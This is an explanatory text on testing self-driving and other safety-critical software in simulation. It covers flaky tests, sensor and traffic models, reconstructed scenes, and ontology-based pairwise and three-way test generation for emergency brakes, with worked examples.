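*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and discards them.

Amini and colleagues give a good reason not to discard flaky tests. They watched videos of 40 such tests and found only one with a physically impossible run, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. The others could have been real driving. In nine of them, the car hit another vehicle in some runs and avoided it in others. A car that crashes in three out of ten nearly identical runs has very little margin for error. Discarding the test would hide this weakness, which matters because no two situations on a real road are exactly alike.

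Running each test only once can hide failures. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests of Pylot once each and found 19 in which it broke the rule on keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. When they ran random tests ten times each and kept the worst result, they found 66.

### Causes and remedies

Part of the variation is intentional. A simulator may choose a pedestrian's next move at random, and testers can repeat that choice by fixing the *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random values. The unintended variation is harder to remove. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several likely causes:

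- The simulator carries out tasks at the same time, such as reading sensors and moving vehicles, and they finish in a different order in each run.
- Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of a sum can change its last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different result from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).
- Some programs schedule events by the real clock instead of the simulated one, so a slow computer produces a different run from a fast one.
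- Many simulators use game engines, whose designers may have cared more about fast graphics than about exact repetition.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still reports the problem, and again lists physics calculations, image rendering and simultaneous tasks as causes. One of the two inconsistent systems it studies is a mobile robot.

The most direct remedy is *lock-step* time. The simulated clock stops until the driving software has responded, so a slow computer makes the run take longer but doesn't change the order of events. This would have prevented the growing lag in ViViD. But it also hides slow software. If the software takes half a second to respond, the simulated pedestrian waits, whereas a real one would keep walking. Testers therefore have to measure the delay on the car's own computer and add it to the simulation. Lock-step also relies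 on the simulator's own code being correct. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that a sensor bug, which lock-step doesn't fix, caused the changing collision counts at the barrier.

Testers can measure the remaining variation by repeating runs. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts 5 minutes. Ten runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure. If a car crashes in one run out of ten on average, the chance that all ten runs pass is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Testers would need 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%, which takes more than six hours for a single scenario at 13 minutes per run.

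To save time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that predict from one run whether a test is likely to be flaky, so that testers repeat only the tests flagged as likely flaky. The classifiers scored between 82% and 96% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed flaky tests and false alarms. A tester would have to train a new classifier for each combination of simulator and driving system, and the training requires many repeated runs.

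*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running the same test in two different simulators and giving more weight to results that agree. This can expose a bug that only one of them has, such as a barrier that cars can drive through. But if neither simulator models a wet road properly, the car may stop in time in both when a real car would not.

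## Where do the system's inputs come from?

A simulator stores the exact position of every pedestrian it models, so testers have to decide how much of that information to give the system under test. They can send it a camera image in which a neural network still has to find the person. They can send a list of objects, with an entry such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, moving left at 2 metres per second". Or they can send the braking program a single number, such as 3 seconds to collision. Each shortcut reduces the computation needed but prevents the tests from revealing a group of failures.

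| What the simulator supplies | Failures the test can reveal | Failures it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, such as images | Missed or invented objects, and wrong decisions | Those that start with an effect the sensor model leaves out |
| A list of detected objects | Wrong decisions, such as pulling out in front of a car that will not give way | Missed, invented or misclassified objects |
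| State variables, such as distance and speed | Wrong control, such as braking too late | Errors in measuring those values, or in choosing which object matters |

Suppose a network mistakes a traffic cone for a person. In a test that feeds the network images, the car brakes for no reason and the testers find the fault. If the object list comes from the simulator's records instead, the cone is already labeled correctly and the network never runs, so the test misses the fault. Testers can add errors to the list on purpose, but they first have to know which errors the network makes.

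Object lists are still useful for testing decisions. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) point out that simulators without images are fast enough to run large numbers of scenarios, which suits tests of merging and turning. Crashes are also easier to explain, because the car had a correct list and still chose badly. The team had to leave out end-to-end systems, which use a single network to turn images into driving commands, because they cannot run on an object list.

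*FlowSim* (2026) describes a way to test end-to-end systems without images. The first part of the neural network in such a system converts an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and the rest computes how to drive from them. FlowSim generates the features directly. This saves the work of drawing and processing an image, but the test skips the first part of the network, which might miss a pedestrian. FlowSim also imitates the features of one trained network, so developers who retrain the network would probably have to retrain the simulator too.

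### Cameras, lidar and radar

To draw a camera image, a program works out which surface lies behind each pixel, what colour it has and how much light falls on it. The position of an object in the image follows from simple geometry. If a point is *x* metres to the side of the camera's axis and *z* metres ahead, it appears

*f* · *x* / *z*

pixels from the centre, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The same formula gives sizes. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall fills 85 pixels at a distance of 20 metres, but only 22 pixels at 78 metres, where SMIRK has to start looking for pedestrians at its top speed.

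The geometry is exact, so simulated images differ from real ones mainly in what the program draws. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real recording with a similar simulated scene and point out differences in the general look of the image, the shape of the vehicles, the road markings and the depiction of road users. They add that testers must test separately whether any of these differences changes how the car drives. For example, a network may work well under flat lighting but fail when lane markings are too clean.

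Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. The simplest model, *ray casting*, draws a straight line from the sensor in each direction the laser would point, finds the first surface it meets and records the distance. If neighbouring rays are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so about three rays in each sweep hit a person half a metre wide. A network has to recognise the person from a few such rows of points.

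A basic ray caster returns a distance for every ray that meets a surface. Real pulses can fail to return from a black car or a wet road, and they can bounce off rain or exhaust fumes. A more detailed model therefore calculates each echo's strength and drops the weak ones.

Radar is harder to model because radio waves reflect off metal and travel by several routes. An echo that reaches the sensor after bouncing off a crash barrier can look like a second car. An echo's strength also falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the signal. Radar measures speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. For a 77-gigahertz car radar and an object approaching at 10 metres per second, this change is about 5.1 kilohertz.

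Some simulators trace these reflections. A faster method takes the true list of objects, adds small random errors and removes a few entries. It cannot produce the phantom car behind the barrier unless someone has programmed that error. This matters in a system like SMIRK, which uses its camera only after the radar has detected something.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a simulator to match a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor. They gave the virtual depth sensor the same resolution as the real one, 256 by 192 points, and the same optical parameters. Even so, differences between simulated and real sensing changed the car's behaviour more than differences in steering and movement did. The experiments used a model car indoors, so this finding may not hold for a full-sized car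 on a wet road.

### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

Artists build the streets in a conventional simulator from hand-made 3D models, and the resulting images look visibly different from real ones. *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, reports this difference in the simulator CARLA. Since about 2020, researchers have instead rebuilt streets from recordings made by cars that drove through them.

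A *neural radiance field* is a network that stores one scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program asks the network about many points along one line of sight and adds up the answers, which is slow. *Gaussian splatting* stores the scene as a large number of soft-edged, coloured blobs instead. Each blob has a position, a shape and an opacity, and the program draws them in order of distance. In both methods, the colour of a pixel is

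*C* = *α*₁*c*₁ + (1 − *α*₁)*α*₂*c*₂ + (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)*α*₃*c*₃ + …

where *c* is the colour and *α* the opacity of each blob or point, starting with the nearest. If a red blob with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a solid grey wall, the pixel is 60% red and 40% grey.

The program begins with a rough guess, draws the scene from the real camera's positions, compares the result with the recorded images and adjusts the blobs until the two match. Because the blobs are separate items, engineers can delete or move a parked car. *Real2Sim* (2026) stresses this advantage and adds a physics simulation that works directly on the blobs. Other researchers have adapted the method to lidar, and *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) cites two such versions.

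These reconstructions are most reliable along the path the recording car took. If it drove past a parked van on the right, the van may hide the pavement behind it in every image. A tested car that takes a different path needs a view of that pavement, which the program has to guess. *FlowSim* describes this as a general weakness of reconstructions.

Testers can check the guesses by measuring image quality. *SimScale* (2025) discards reconstructions whose images from new viewpoints score below 27 decibels on a standard measure of similarity, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.5% of the brightness range. Because the score is an average, it can hide a serious error in a small part of the image, such as a distant pedestrian. A better check is to run the driving software's own object detector on the images, or to let the software drive in the simulation.

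*Instant NuRec* (2026) presents a program that rebuilds a scene in a single pass through a neural network, whereas the older NuRec program optimises each scene separately. The developers measured image similarity and how well a detector found objects in three dimensions. They then ran five versions of driving software in both programs' scenes, with everything else unchanged, and the versions ranked in the same order in each set.

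That result supports using the faster program in place of the slower one, but it does not show whether either matches a real street. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared a reconstruction-based simulator with real drives under the same driving software, and found a correlation above 0.9 on both of its measures, over 138 events at intersections and 75 on curves. A high correlation means that the events that were difficult in reality were also difficult in the simulator. It does not rule out a constant error, because the correlation would be perfect even if the simulated car always kept half a metre further away than the real one.

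### Images that a network invents

A *generative world model* is a network that has learned from many recordings what usually comes next. It can generate views that no camera recorded, such as the flooded streets and stray elephants that Waymo generates. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) starts from one camera image and a simple animated map showing where the road and vehicles are. It turns each new state of the map into a realistic image.

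The map also serves as the ground truth for judging the test, which makes a new kind of error possible. If the map contains a pedestrian but the network draws only a vague shadow, the test oracle will count a collision as a fault in the driving software, even though the pedestrian was never properly visible. This mismatch is much less likely in a conventional simulator, which draws the pedestrian from the same data it uses to judge the test.

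NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec on 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, about 2.8 hours of driving, using four kinds of driving software. The four ranked in the same order by total incidents in both simulators. That would happen by chance one time in 24, and the number of incidents could still differ between the simulators. The comparison also covered only drives that stayed close to the recorded path, where NuRec is a good stand-in for reality. The main reason to use a generative model is to simulate driving that the recordings don't cover, and NuRec cannot serve as the reference for that.

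### Why replayed traffic misleads

A simulation needs other road users to behave realistically as well as look realistic. The simplest way to move them is a fixed script, like the SMIRK pedestrian who crosses at 2 metres per second whatever the car does. Scripts can also contain triggers. In *Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios*, Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann (2023) test a traffic jam assistant in a scene where another car cuts in. They describe such scenes in a standard format that links triggers to actions. An instruction might be "when the tested car is 15 metres behind, move into its lane". Scripts are easy to repeat and understand, but someone has to write each one.

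Replaying recorded traffic takes less effort and reproduces the movements of real people. Replay works as long as the tested car does what the recording car did. If the tested car brakes where the recording car did not, the car behind still follows its recorded path, as in Waymo's replayed takeovers. Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the tested car brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The replayed car hits it after 3.7 seconds, whereas a real driver who took one second to react and then braked equally hard would have stopped 5 metres behind.

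Replay can also make a bad driving system look good. If someone in the recording slowed down to let the recording car merge, the replayed car slows down again and opens the same gap for the tested car, even if the tested car has not signalled or arrives two seconds later.

Some of the newest simulators still use recorded traffic that does not react to the tested car. AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, the three closed-loop simulators in *Lao Siji* (2026), draw new images for whatever path the car takes, but in the AlpaSim competition that *Lao Siji* entered, the other vehicles replay the recording.

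### Traffic that follows a formula

The usual alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead. At each step it gives a vehicle the acceleration

*a* · [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

where *a* is its normal maximum acceleration, *v* its speed, *v*₀ the speed its driver would like and *s* the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap *s*\* grows with speed and with how fast the vehicle is closing in. If both cars travel at the same speed, *s*\* is a minimum distance plus the distance covered in a chosen time, for example 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel.

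Suppose an IDM car is travelling at 15 metres per second with a desired speed of 20, and *a* is 1 metre per second squared. The desired gap is 24.5 metres. With the next car 50 metres ahead, the formula gives a gentle acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared. The tested car, 10 metres ahead in the next lane, then indicates and begins to move over. The IDM car's acceleration doesn't change, because the formula includes only the car ahead in the same lane. Once the tested car counts as being in that lane, *s* drops to 10 metres and the IDM car brakes at 5.3 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. A human driver would probably have slowed down earlier.

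*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) introduces nuPlan, a driving benchmark that offers both replayed traffic and traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Only vehicles follow the IDM. The designers chose not to make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. Each test lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort and keeping a safe time to collision. Causing a crash or leaving the road reduces the score to zero.

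*CaRL* (2025), a paper on driving software that learns by trial and error in simulation, reports benchmark scores in replayed traffic and in traffic simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). One entry, which repeats what the human driver did, scores 93.5 in replayed traffic and 80.3 in IDM traffic. Its score drops because the IDM cars no longer leave the gaps that the real cars left, and a recording can't adjust to that. Among the systems under test, Diffusion Planner, which imitates recorded drivers, falls from 90 to 83, while CaRL's own software barely changes.

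### Traffic learned from recordings

A learned traffic model is trained on many recordings to predict what each driver will do next. Hagedorn and colleagues added one called SMART to nuPlan. It divides movement into short standard pieces and predicts the next piece much as a language model predicts the next word, using updated information about the scene every half second. Over an 8-second run, its vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from where the real ones had been at the same moment, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM. Unlike IDM vehicles, SMART vehicles respond to cars in neighbouring lanes.

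The team ran 14 drivers, including the human recording, in both IDM and SMART traffic. On the standard set of 1,090 scenarios, almost all of them scored lower with SMART, usually by 2 to 8 points. In a smaller test of lane changes in dense traffic, some scores fell much further. GC-PGP, which imitates human drivers, fell from 61 to 0, while the rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 62 to 46. There were only ten scenarios at that density, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the drops suggest that IDM traffic had been making lane changes too easy.

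In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with cars controlled by a different learned model, a diffusion model that turns random noise into movements step by step. Both teams used nuPlan's set of hard scenarios. Their scores agree to within about a point in IDM traffic but disagree completely in learned traffic.

| Driver | IDM traffic (both teams) | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
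|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 69 and 69 | 64 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 and 75 | 74 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitates humans) | 59 and 60 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates humans) | 68 and 69 | 63 | 76 |

A developer would choose PDM-Closed over PlanTF after testing both in SMART traffic, but would choose PlanTF after testing them in diffusion traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that PDM-Closed, which is rule-based, had exploited the simple behaviour of IDM cars. Hagedorn and colleagues find that PDM-Closed still beats every system that only imitates humans.

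The disagreement probably comes partly from how much of the traffic each team's model controlled. Peng and colleagues used distance, relative speed and direction to choose the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, let only those react, and replayed the rest. Their traffic therefore stays closer to the recording, which helps the recorded human and perhaps also software that imitates humans. In SMART traffic, every simulated vehicle can drift from the recording.

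Neither score is the true one. Both teams showed that their simulated vehicles move more like recorded vehicles than IDM cars do, but recordings contain few examples of people responding to a car that behaves strangely, as a faulty automated car does. Hagedorn and colleagues also made SMART always choose the most probable movement so that tests would be repeatable, which removes the unusual drivers a safety test most needs. Until someone compares these models with real reactions to automated cars, it seems wise to run important tests in more than one kind of traffic and to distrust any ranking that changes with the traffic.

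### Drivers who reason about other drivers

Realistic behaviour can come from recordings or, as in Li, Oyler and colleagues' *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions* (2016), from an assumption about how people think. Their paper matches the description of the only fully virtual test that scored well for rigour in Myllyaho and colleagues' *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*.

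A *level-0* driver reacts without considering what others will do. In this model, such a driver brakes if the car ahead is too close or getting closer, otherwise keeps going, and never changes lane. A *level-1* driver assumes that everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response. A *level-2* driver does the same but assumes that everyone else is level-1. Li and colleagues stopped at level 2 because people in experiments rarely reason at level 3.

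The road is a three-lane motorway with cars travelling at 62 to 98 km/h. For each of the five nearest positions around the car, a driver registers only whether a vehicle is close (within 21 metres), at a medium distance or far away, and whether it is approaching. Together with the driver's own lane, this gives 3¹¹, or 177,147, possible observations. For each one, the driver can keep going, accelerate or brake gently, accelerate or brake hard, or change lane to either side.

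"Best" means the highest average reward, which at each step is

*R* = 10,000*c* + 5*v* + *h* + *e*

- *c* is −1 if another car enters the driver's safe zone, a box of 6 by 2 metres around the car, and 0 otherwise.
- *v* is the speed above or below 80 km/h, in metres per second, divided by 2.5.
- *h* is −1, 0 or 1 if the car ahead is close, at a medium distance or far away.
- *e* is 0 for keeping going, −5 for hard braking or hard acceleration, and −1 for any other action.

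A driver at 98 km/h on an open road earns 11 points per step. One intrusion into the safe zone cancels the points from more than 900 such steps, so the scoring rewards speed but gives far more weight to avoiding a crash. The program finds each level's behaviour by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more points. This method guarantees only a local optimum, so the learned behaviour approximates the theory's best response.

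Li and colleagues then put two automated controllers into this traffic. The first assumes that the two cars behind will respond to each action in the worst way for the controller, and picks the action with the best outcome. The second, a decision tree, compares all 49 pairs of two successive actions and assumes that the other cars will keep their speed and lane. A test ends when any car enters the controller's safe zone. For each number of cars on the road, the team ran 10,000 tests of 200 seconds.

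Among level-0 drivers, neither controller had any violations. The team then used a mixture of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers. With 20 cars on the road, the decision tree had a violation in 31.8% of the runs. Adjusting two of its settings lowered this to 27.5%. The decision tree was still safer and faster than the other controller, although it needed more computing time.

Many of the violations began when two cars changed lane at once. The controller's car pulled out to overtake just as the car ahead did, or moved into the middle lane as another car entered it from the far side. Level-0 drivers never change lane, so simulations with only level-0 drivers could not have revealed these violations. The rate of violations rose with the number of cars, then fell in very dense traffic because everyone drives slowly and stays in lane.

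The model is better at finding situations that a controller handles badly than at predicting how often they occur. A run covers about 4.4 kilometres at 80 km/h, and 31.8% of runs produced a near-collision, which is far more than on real motorways. The controllers were simple, and the simulated traffic may be harsher than real traffic. The shares of the three levels come from laboratory experiments with coordination games, not from observing drivers. The results also depend on how level 0 is defined, because the other levels build on it. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019) applies the idea to junctions without traffic lights and uses an aggressive level-0 driver who expects everyone else to give way.

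### A virtual patient

The same choices arise when the environment is a human body. An automated insulin pump uses readings from a glucose sensor under the skin to set the insulin dose. In a fully virtual test, equations for a patient's metabolism calculate how meals and insulin change blood glucose, and a model of the sensor converts the result into a reading.

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which follows blood glucose with a delay. In a simple model, the reading *S* changes at a rate of (*B* − *S*)/*τ*, where *B* is the true blood value and *τ* is the delay. If *τ* is 10 minutes and blood sugar falls by a steady 2 milligrams per decilitre per minute, the reading is 20 milligrams per decilitre too high. When the patient reaches 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar, the pump receives a value of 90 and may keep giving insulin. This failure won't occur in the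 test if testers give the pump the true blood value, just as a car's failure to detect a pedestrian won't occur if they give the car a list of objects.

Replay also fails for insulin pumps, because a recording of a real patient's glucose reflects the doses that patient received. If the pump being tested gives twice as much insulin, the recorded values do not fall any further, so a dangerous overdose looks harmless.

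## How does an ontology produce test cases?

Testers who write scenarios one at a time will mostly write the ones they already have in mind. With an ontology, they describe the things that can occur around the system and the rules that connect them, and a program works out the combinations.

An ontology of this kind models the system's environment rather than its behaviour, according to an abstract from the A-MOST 2020 testing workshop. Testers can therefore use the same ontology for two competing emergency brakes. But it provides only the test inputs, so they still need a separate test oracle.

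### A small driving ontology

An ontology is made of *concepts*, such as a road or a pedestrian. A concept can have *attributes*, each with a list of possible values. *Composition* links concepts when one is part of another, and *inheritance* links them when one is a special kind of another. *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions* (Wotawa, 2022) formally defines an ontology as a set of seven items, (*C*, *A*, *D*, *ω*, *R*, *τ*, *ψ*). The right-hand column applies the definition to a small example.

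| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Concepts | Scenario, road, weather, road user, car, cyclist, pedestrian |
| *A* | Attributes | Type of road, condition of the weather, motion |
| *D* | Values | Motorway, rural, city, clear, rain, fog and so on |
| *ω* | The attributes of each concept and their values | A road's type is motorway, rural or city |
| *R* | Pairs of related concepts | (scenario, road), (road user, cyclist) |
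| *τ* | The kind of each relation | A road is part of a scenario; a cyclist is a kind of road user |
| *ψ* | How many parts a concept can have | A scenario has exactly one road user |

This definition cannot include rules such as "no pedestrians on motorways", so testers have to add them in the next step. Richer languages, such as the Web Ontology Language (OWL), can store rules in the ontology itself.

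How much detail an ontology should include depends on the system under test (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023, *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing*). The colour of a pedestrian's coat matters for a neural network that has to find the pedestrian in an image, but not for a route planner that receives a finished list of objects.

To avoid forgetting whole areas, testers can sort the contents into layers. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, describe five, which Bagschik and colleagues proposed in their 2018 work on creating scenes from an ontology:

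1. the layout and surface of the road
2. traffic lights, signs and other infrastructure
3. temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks
4. objects, including road users, and what they do
5. weather and light

The small ontology includes elements from layers 1, 4 and 5. It has no roadworks, and because it has no traffic lights, it can't produce a test in which the car runs a red light.

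A *scene* is a snapshot of all these things at one moment, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes. Rules about where things can be are enough to create a scene. A scenario must also specify what each road user does next, which is why the small ontology includes motion.

### From ontology to simulator in five steps

Li, Tao and Wotawa (2020), in *Ontology-based test generation for automated and autonomous driving functions*, set out a process that turns such a description into simulated drives:

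1. Engineers describe the vehicle's surroundings in an ontology.
2. A program converts the ontology into an *input model*, which lists the factors to vary, the values of each factor and the constraints on combining them.
3. A second program selects combinations of values. Each combination is an *abstract test*, such as "city, fog, pedestrian, crossing".
4. A script replaces the words with exact numbers, which gives a *concrete test*.
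5. The simulator runs the concrete test, and a test oracle judges the result.

For the small ontology, step 2 produces four factors (road, weather, road user and motion) with three values each. The three kinds of road user become values of one factor because a scenario contains only one of them.

The conversion is harder when a scenario can contain several things of the same kind. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows up to two pedestrians, so each pedestrian needs its own factors for speed, position, direction and so on. If a scenario has only one pedestrian, the second can't have a speed, so the program adds a constraint that sets all the missing pedestrian's factors to "NULL".

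Li, Tao and Wotawa compare two conversion algorithms on ontologies of different sizes. Wotawa's lecture slides show why the choice of algorithm matters, using an example about text instead of traffic. A text has up to two sentences, each with up to two words and a punctuation mark. An early algorithm first generates 15 tests for a single sentence, then treats each finished sentence as one value. Adding "no sentence" as a sixteenth value gives 16 × 16 combinations for the two sentences, or 255 tests after leaving out the empty text.

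Klück and colleagues instead use an algorithm that passes every word and punctuation mark up to the top level, so the program generates tests only once, from six factors with at most four values each. About 20 tests would be enough to cover every pair of values. This reduction in tests matters far more in traffic, where every vehicle has several factors.

### Why nine tests become eleven

The four factors of the small ontology have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. A simulator could run all of them, but each additional three-value factor triples the number. *Combinatorial testing*, or *t-way testing*, reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every valid combination of values of any *t* factors occurs in at least one test. Pairwise testing is the case where *t* = 2.

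There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each gives 3 × 3 pairs of values, for a total of 54. Each test sets all four factors, so it covers six of these pairs. Covering all 54 therefore takes at least nine tests, and nine are enough because there is a set of nine in which no pair repeats.

Now suppose the testers bar cyclists and pedestrians from motorways. This removes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations and leaves 63. It would be natural to expect the number of tests to fall too, but it rises to 11:

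- Each kind of weather has to occur on a motorway, which takes three tests, all of them with a car.
- Each kind of weather has to occur with a cyclist, which takes three more tests on other roads.
- The same applies to pedestrians, which takes another three.
- A car still has to appear on a rural road and in a city, which takes two more.

No test can belong to two of these groups, so the minimum is 11 tests, which is how many this table has. "Crossing" means moving across the tested car's path, as a car does when it cuts across motorway lanes.

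| Test | Road | Weather | Road user | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motorway | Clear | Car | Stationary |
| 2 | Motorway | Rain | Car | Crossing |
| 3 | Motorway | Fog | Car | Same direction |
| 4 | Rural | Clear | Cyclist | Crossing |
| 5 | City | Rain | Cyclist | Same direction |
| 6 | Rural | Fog | Cyclist | Stationary |
| 7 | City | Clear | Pedestrian | Same direction |
| 8 | Rural | Rain | Pedestrian | Stationary |
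| 9 | City | Fog | Pedestrian | Crossing |
| 10 | Rural | Rain | Car | Same direction |
| 11 | City | Fog | Car | Stationary |

The next table shows that every valid pair occurs by listing one test for each. The tests follow the order of the second factor's values: clear, rain, fog; car, cyclist, pedestrian; or stationary, crossing, same direction.

| Factors | Valid pairs | Tests that contain them |
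|---|---|---|
| Road and weather | 9 | Motorway 1, 2, 3; rural 4, 8, 6; city 7, 5, 9 |
| Road and road user | 7 | Motorway 1; rural 10, 4, 8; city 11, 5, 7 |
| Road and motion | 9 | Motorway 1, 2, 3; rural 6, 4, 10; city 11, 9, 5 |
| Weather and road user | 9 | Clear 1, 4, 7; rain 2, 5, 8; fog 3, 6, 9 |
| Weather and motion | 9 | Clear 1, 4, 7; rain 8, 2, 5; fog 6, 9, 3 |
| Road user and motion | 9 | Car 1, 2, 3; cyclist 6, 4, 5; pedestrian 8, 9, 7 |

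The 11 tests cover all 52 valid pairs of values, but none has a pedestrian crossing in the rain. Test 8 has a pedestrian in the rain, test 9 has a pedestrian crossing, and test 2 has something crossing in the rain. A car that fails only when all three conditions coincide would pass every test. The tests cover 44 of the 96 valid combinations of three values, or 46%. Without the motorway rule, covering every combination of three values would take 27 tests.

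### From words to numbers

A simulator needs exact values to run a scenario such as "city, fog, pedestrian, crossing". Zhong and colleagues describe three levels of detail that driving researchers commonly use. A *functional scenario* is a description in words, a *logical scenario* gives a range for each quantity, and a *concrete scenario* gives exact values.

For test 9, the logical scenario might specify a speed of 30 to 50 km/h for the car and 1 to 2 metres per second for the pedestrian. In one concrete version, the car travels at 50 km/h and the pedestrian starts 4.5 metres to the side of its path, walking at 1.5 metres per second. The pedestrian takes 3 seconds to reach the car's path, and the car covers about 42 metres in that time. If the pedestrian sets off when the car is 42 metres away, the car has to brake.

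If the pedestrian sets off when the car is 80 metres away, the car takes almost 6 seconds to arrive. By then the pedestrian is 4 metres past the car's path, and the car can drive on even if it fails to detect the pedestrian. Both versions count as "city, fog, pedestrian, crossing" and complete the same entries in the coverage table. Readers therefore learn little from a claim of full pairwise coverage unless the testers also report how they chose the numbers.

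The simulator needs these numbers in a format it can read. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, maintains formats for describing the road network (OpenDRIVE), the road users and their actions (OpenSCENARIO), and the operational design domain (OpenODD). Its OpenXOntology provides shared definitions of the concepts used in these formats. Wotawa presents a general driving ontology, written in OWL, that follows OpenXOntology.

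OpenSCENARIO has two forms. The first stores a scenario's triggers and actions in XML, a structured text format. Klück and colleagues convert their tests into this form. The second is a language for more general descriptions, from which a program can derive many concrete scenarios.

According to *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, triggers and actions are enough to describe simple scenes, such as a car approaching another from behind. Describing several road users who keep reacting to one another is much harder. This difficulty is easy to overlook in a pairwise table, which has a cell for what a pedestrian does but none for how two drivers negotiate a narrow street.

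### What the tests of emergency brakes found

Most of the published results come from Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) and AVL, an Austrian company that develops vehicle technology and test tools. *On the industrial application of combinatorial testing* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes applying the whole process to an automatic emergency brake, from building the ontology to running the tests.

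*Software of autonomous driving systems* (Eigner, 2020), a university press release about the work of Li, Tao and Wotawa, reports that 9 of 319 tests led to accidents. In one, two people approached from different directions at the same time. The brake assistant failed to detect them both, and the car hit one of them hard. Wotawa says the team would not have found such weaknesses as quickly without the generated tests, but the release doesn't compare these tests with tests chosen any other way.

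Wotawa's later slides describe a larger run on an emergency brake. The ontology takes its scenarios and values from Euro NCAP, Europe's safety rating programme for new cars. The input model has 39 factors and 42 constraints. Covering all 71,337 valid pairs of values took 993 tests, and Wotawa reports 17 crashes. Covering all 8.2 million combinations of three values would take 34,634 tests.

Klück and colleagues provide the missing comparison with random tests, on two emergency brake prototypes. Their ontology also draws on Euro NCAP, whose standard tests include a stationary car ahead, a braking car, and a child who steps out from behind an obstacle. It can combine such hazards in one scenario, with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. Their oracle calculates the time to collision throughout the run and counts a value close to zero as a crash. The table gives the number of tests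 that ended in a crash.

| How the tests were chosen | Number of tests | Crashes, brake 1 | Crashes, brake 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average of ten sets) | 978 | 39 | 34 |
| Pairwise | 978 | 36 | 77 |
| Three-way | 21,418 | 1,851 | 1,898 |

Pairwise tests found no more crashes than random tests for brake 1, but about twice as many for brake 2. The team distinguished five types of crash. The three-way tests found all five with each brake, while the pairwise tests of brake 1 never produced a collision with the vehicle in front.

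This crash occurred twice in the 21,418 tests of the three-way set and once in the 9,780 tests of the random sets. At the random rate, it would also occur about twice in a random set as large as the three-way one, so the larger number of tests may fully explain the difference. These results therefore don't show that the crash needs three factors to coincide.

The results for the second pedestrian are stronger evidence for the method. With brake 2, the three-way tests produced 286 frontal collisions with that pedestrian, the pairwise tests produced one, and the 9,780 random tests produced none. However, the researchers who made the comparison also helped to develop the method.

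Other teams have had mixed results. *ComOpT* (2021) presents an open-source tool for finding new tests that add the most coverage within the constraints. Its developers used it on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and found situations in which the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based* (2021) compares coverage-based tests with random ones at a junction, using a car with deliberately planted faults. Both kinds of test triggered about as many of the faults, but the researchers say the coverage-based tests taught them much more about the car's weaknesses in unusual situations.

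Even when both methods find the same number of faults, testers have a good reason to prefer systematic coverage, because a pairwise set lets them say exactly which pairs they have tried. In the study by Klück and colleagues, a random set of tests contained about 80% of the valid pairs on average. The other 20% were missing by chance, and could include a child stepping out in front of a fast car.

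### Full coverage of an incomplete description

Any coverage figure refers to the ontology. If a concept is missing, no test contains it, and the figure still reaches 100%.

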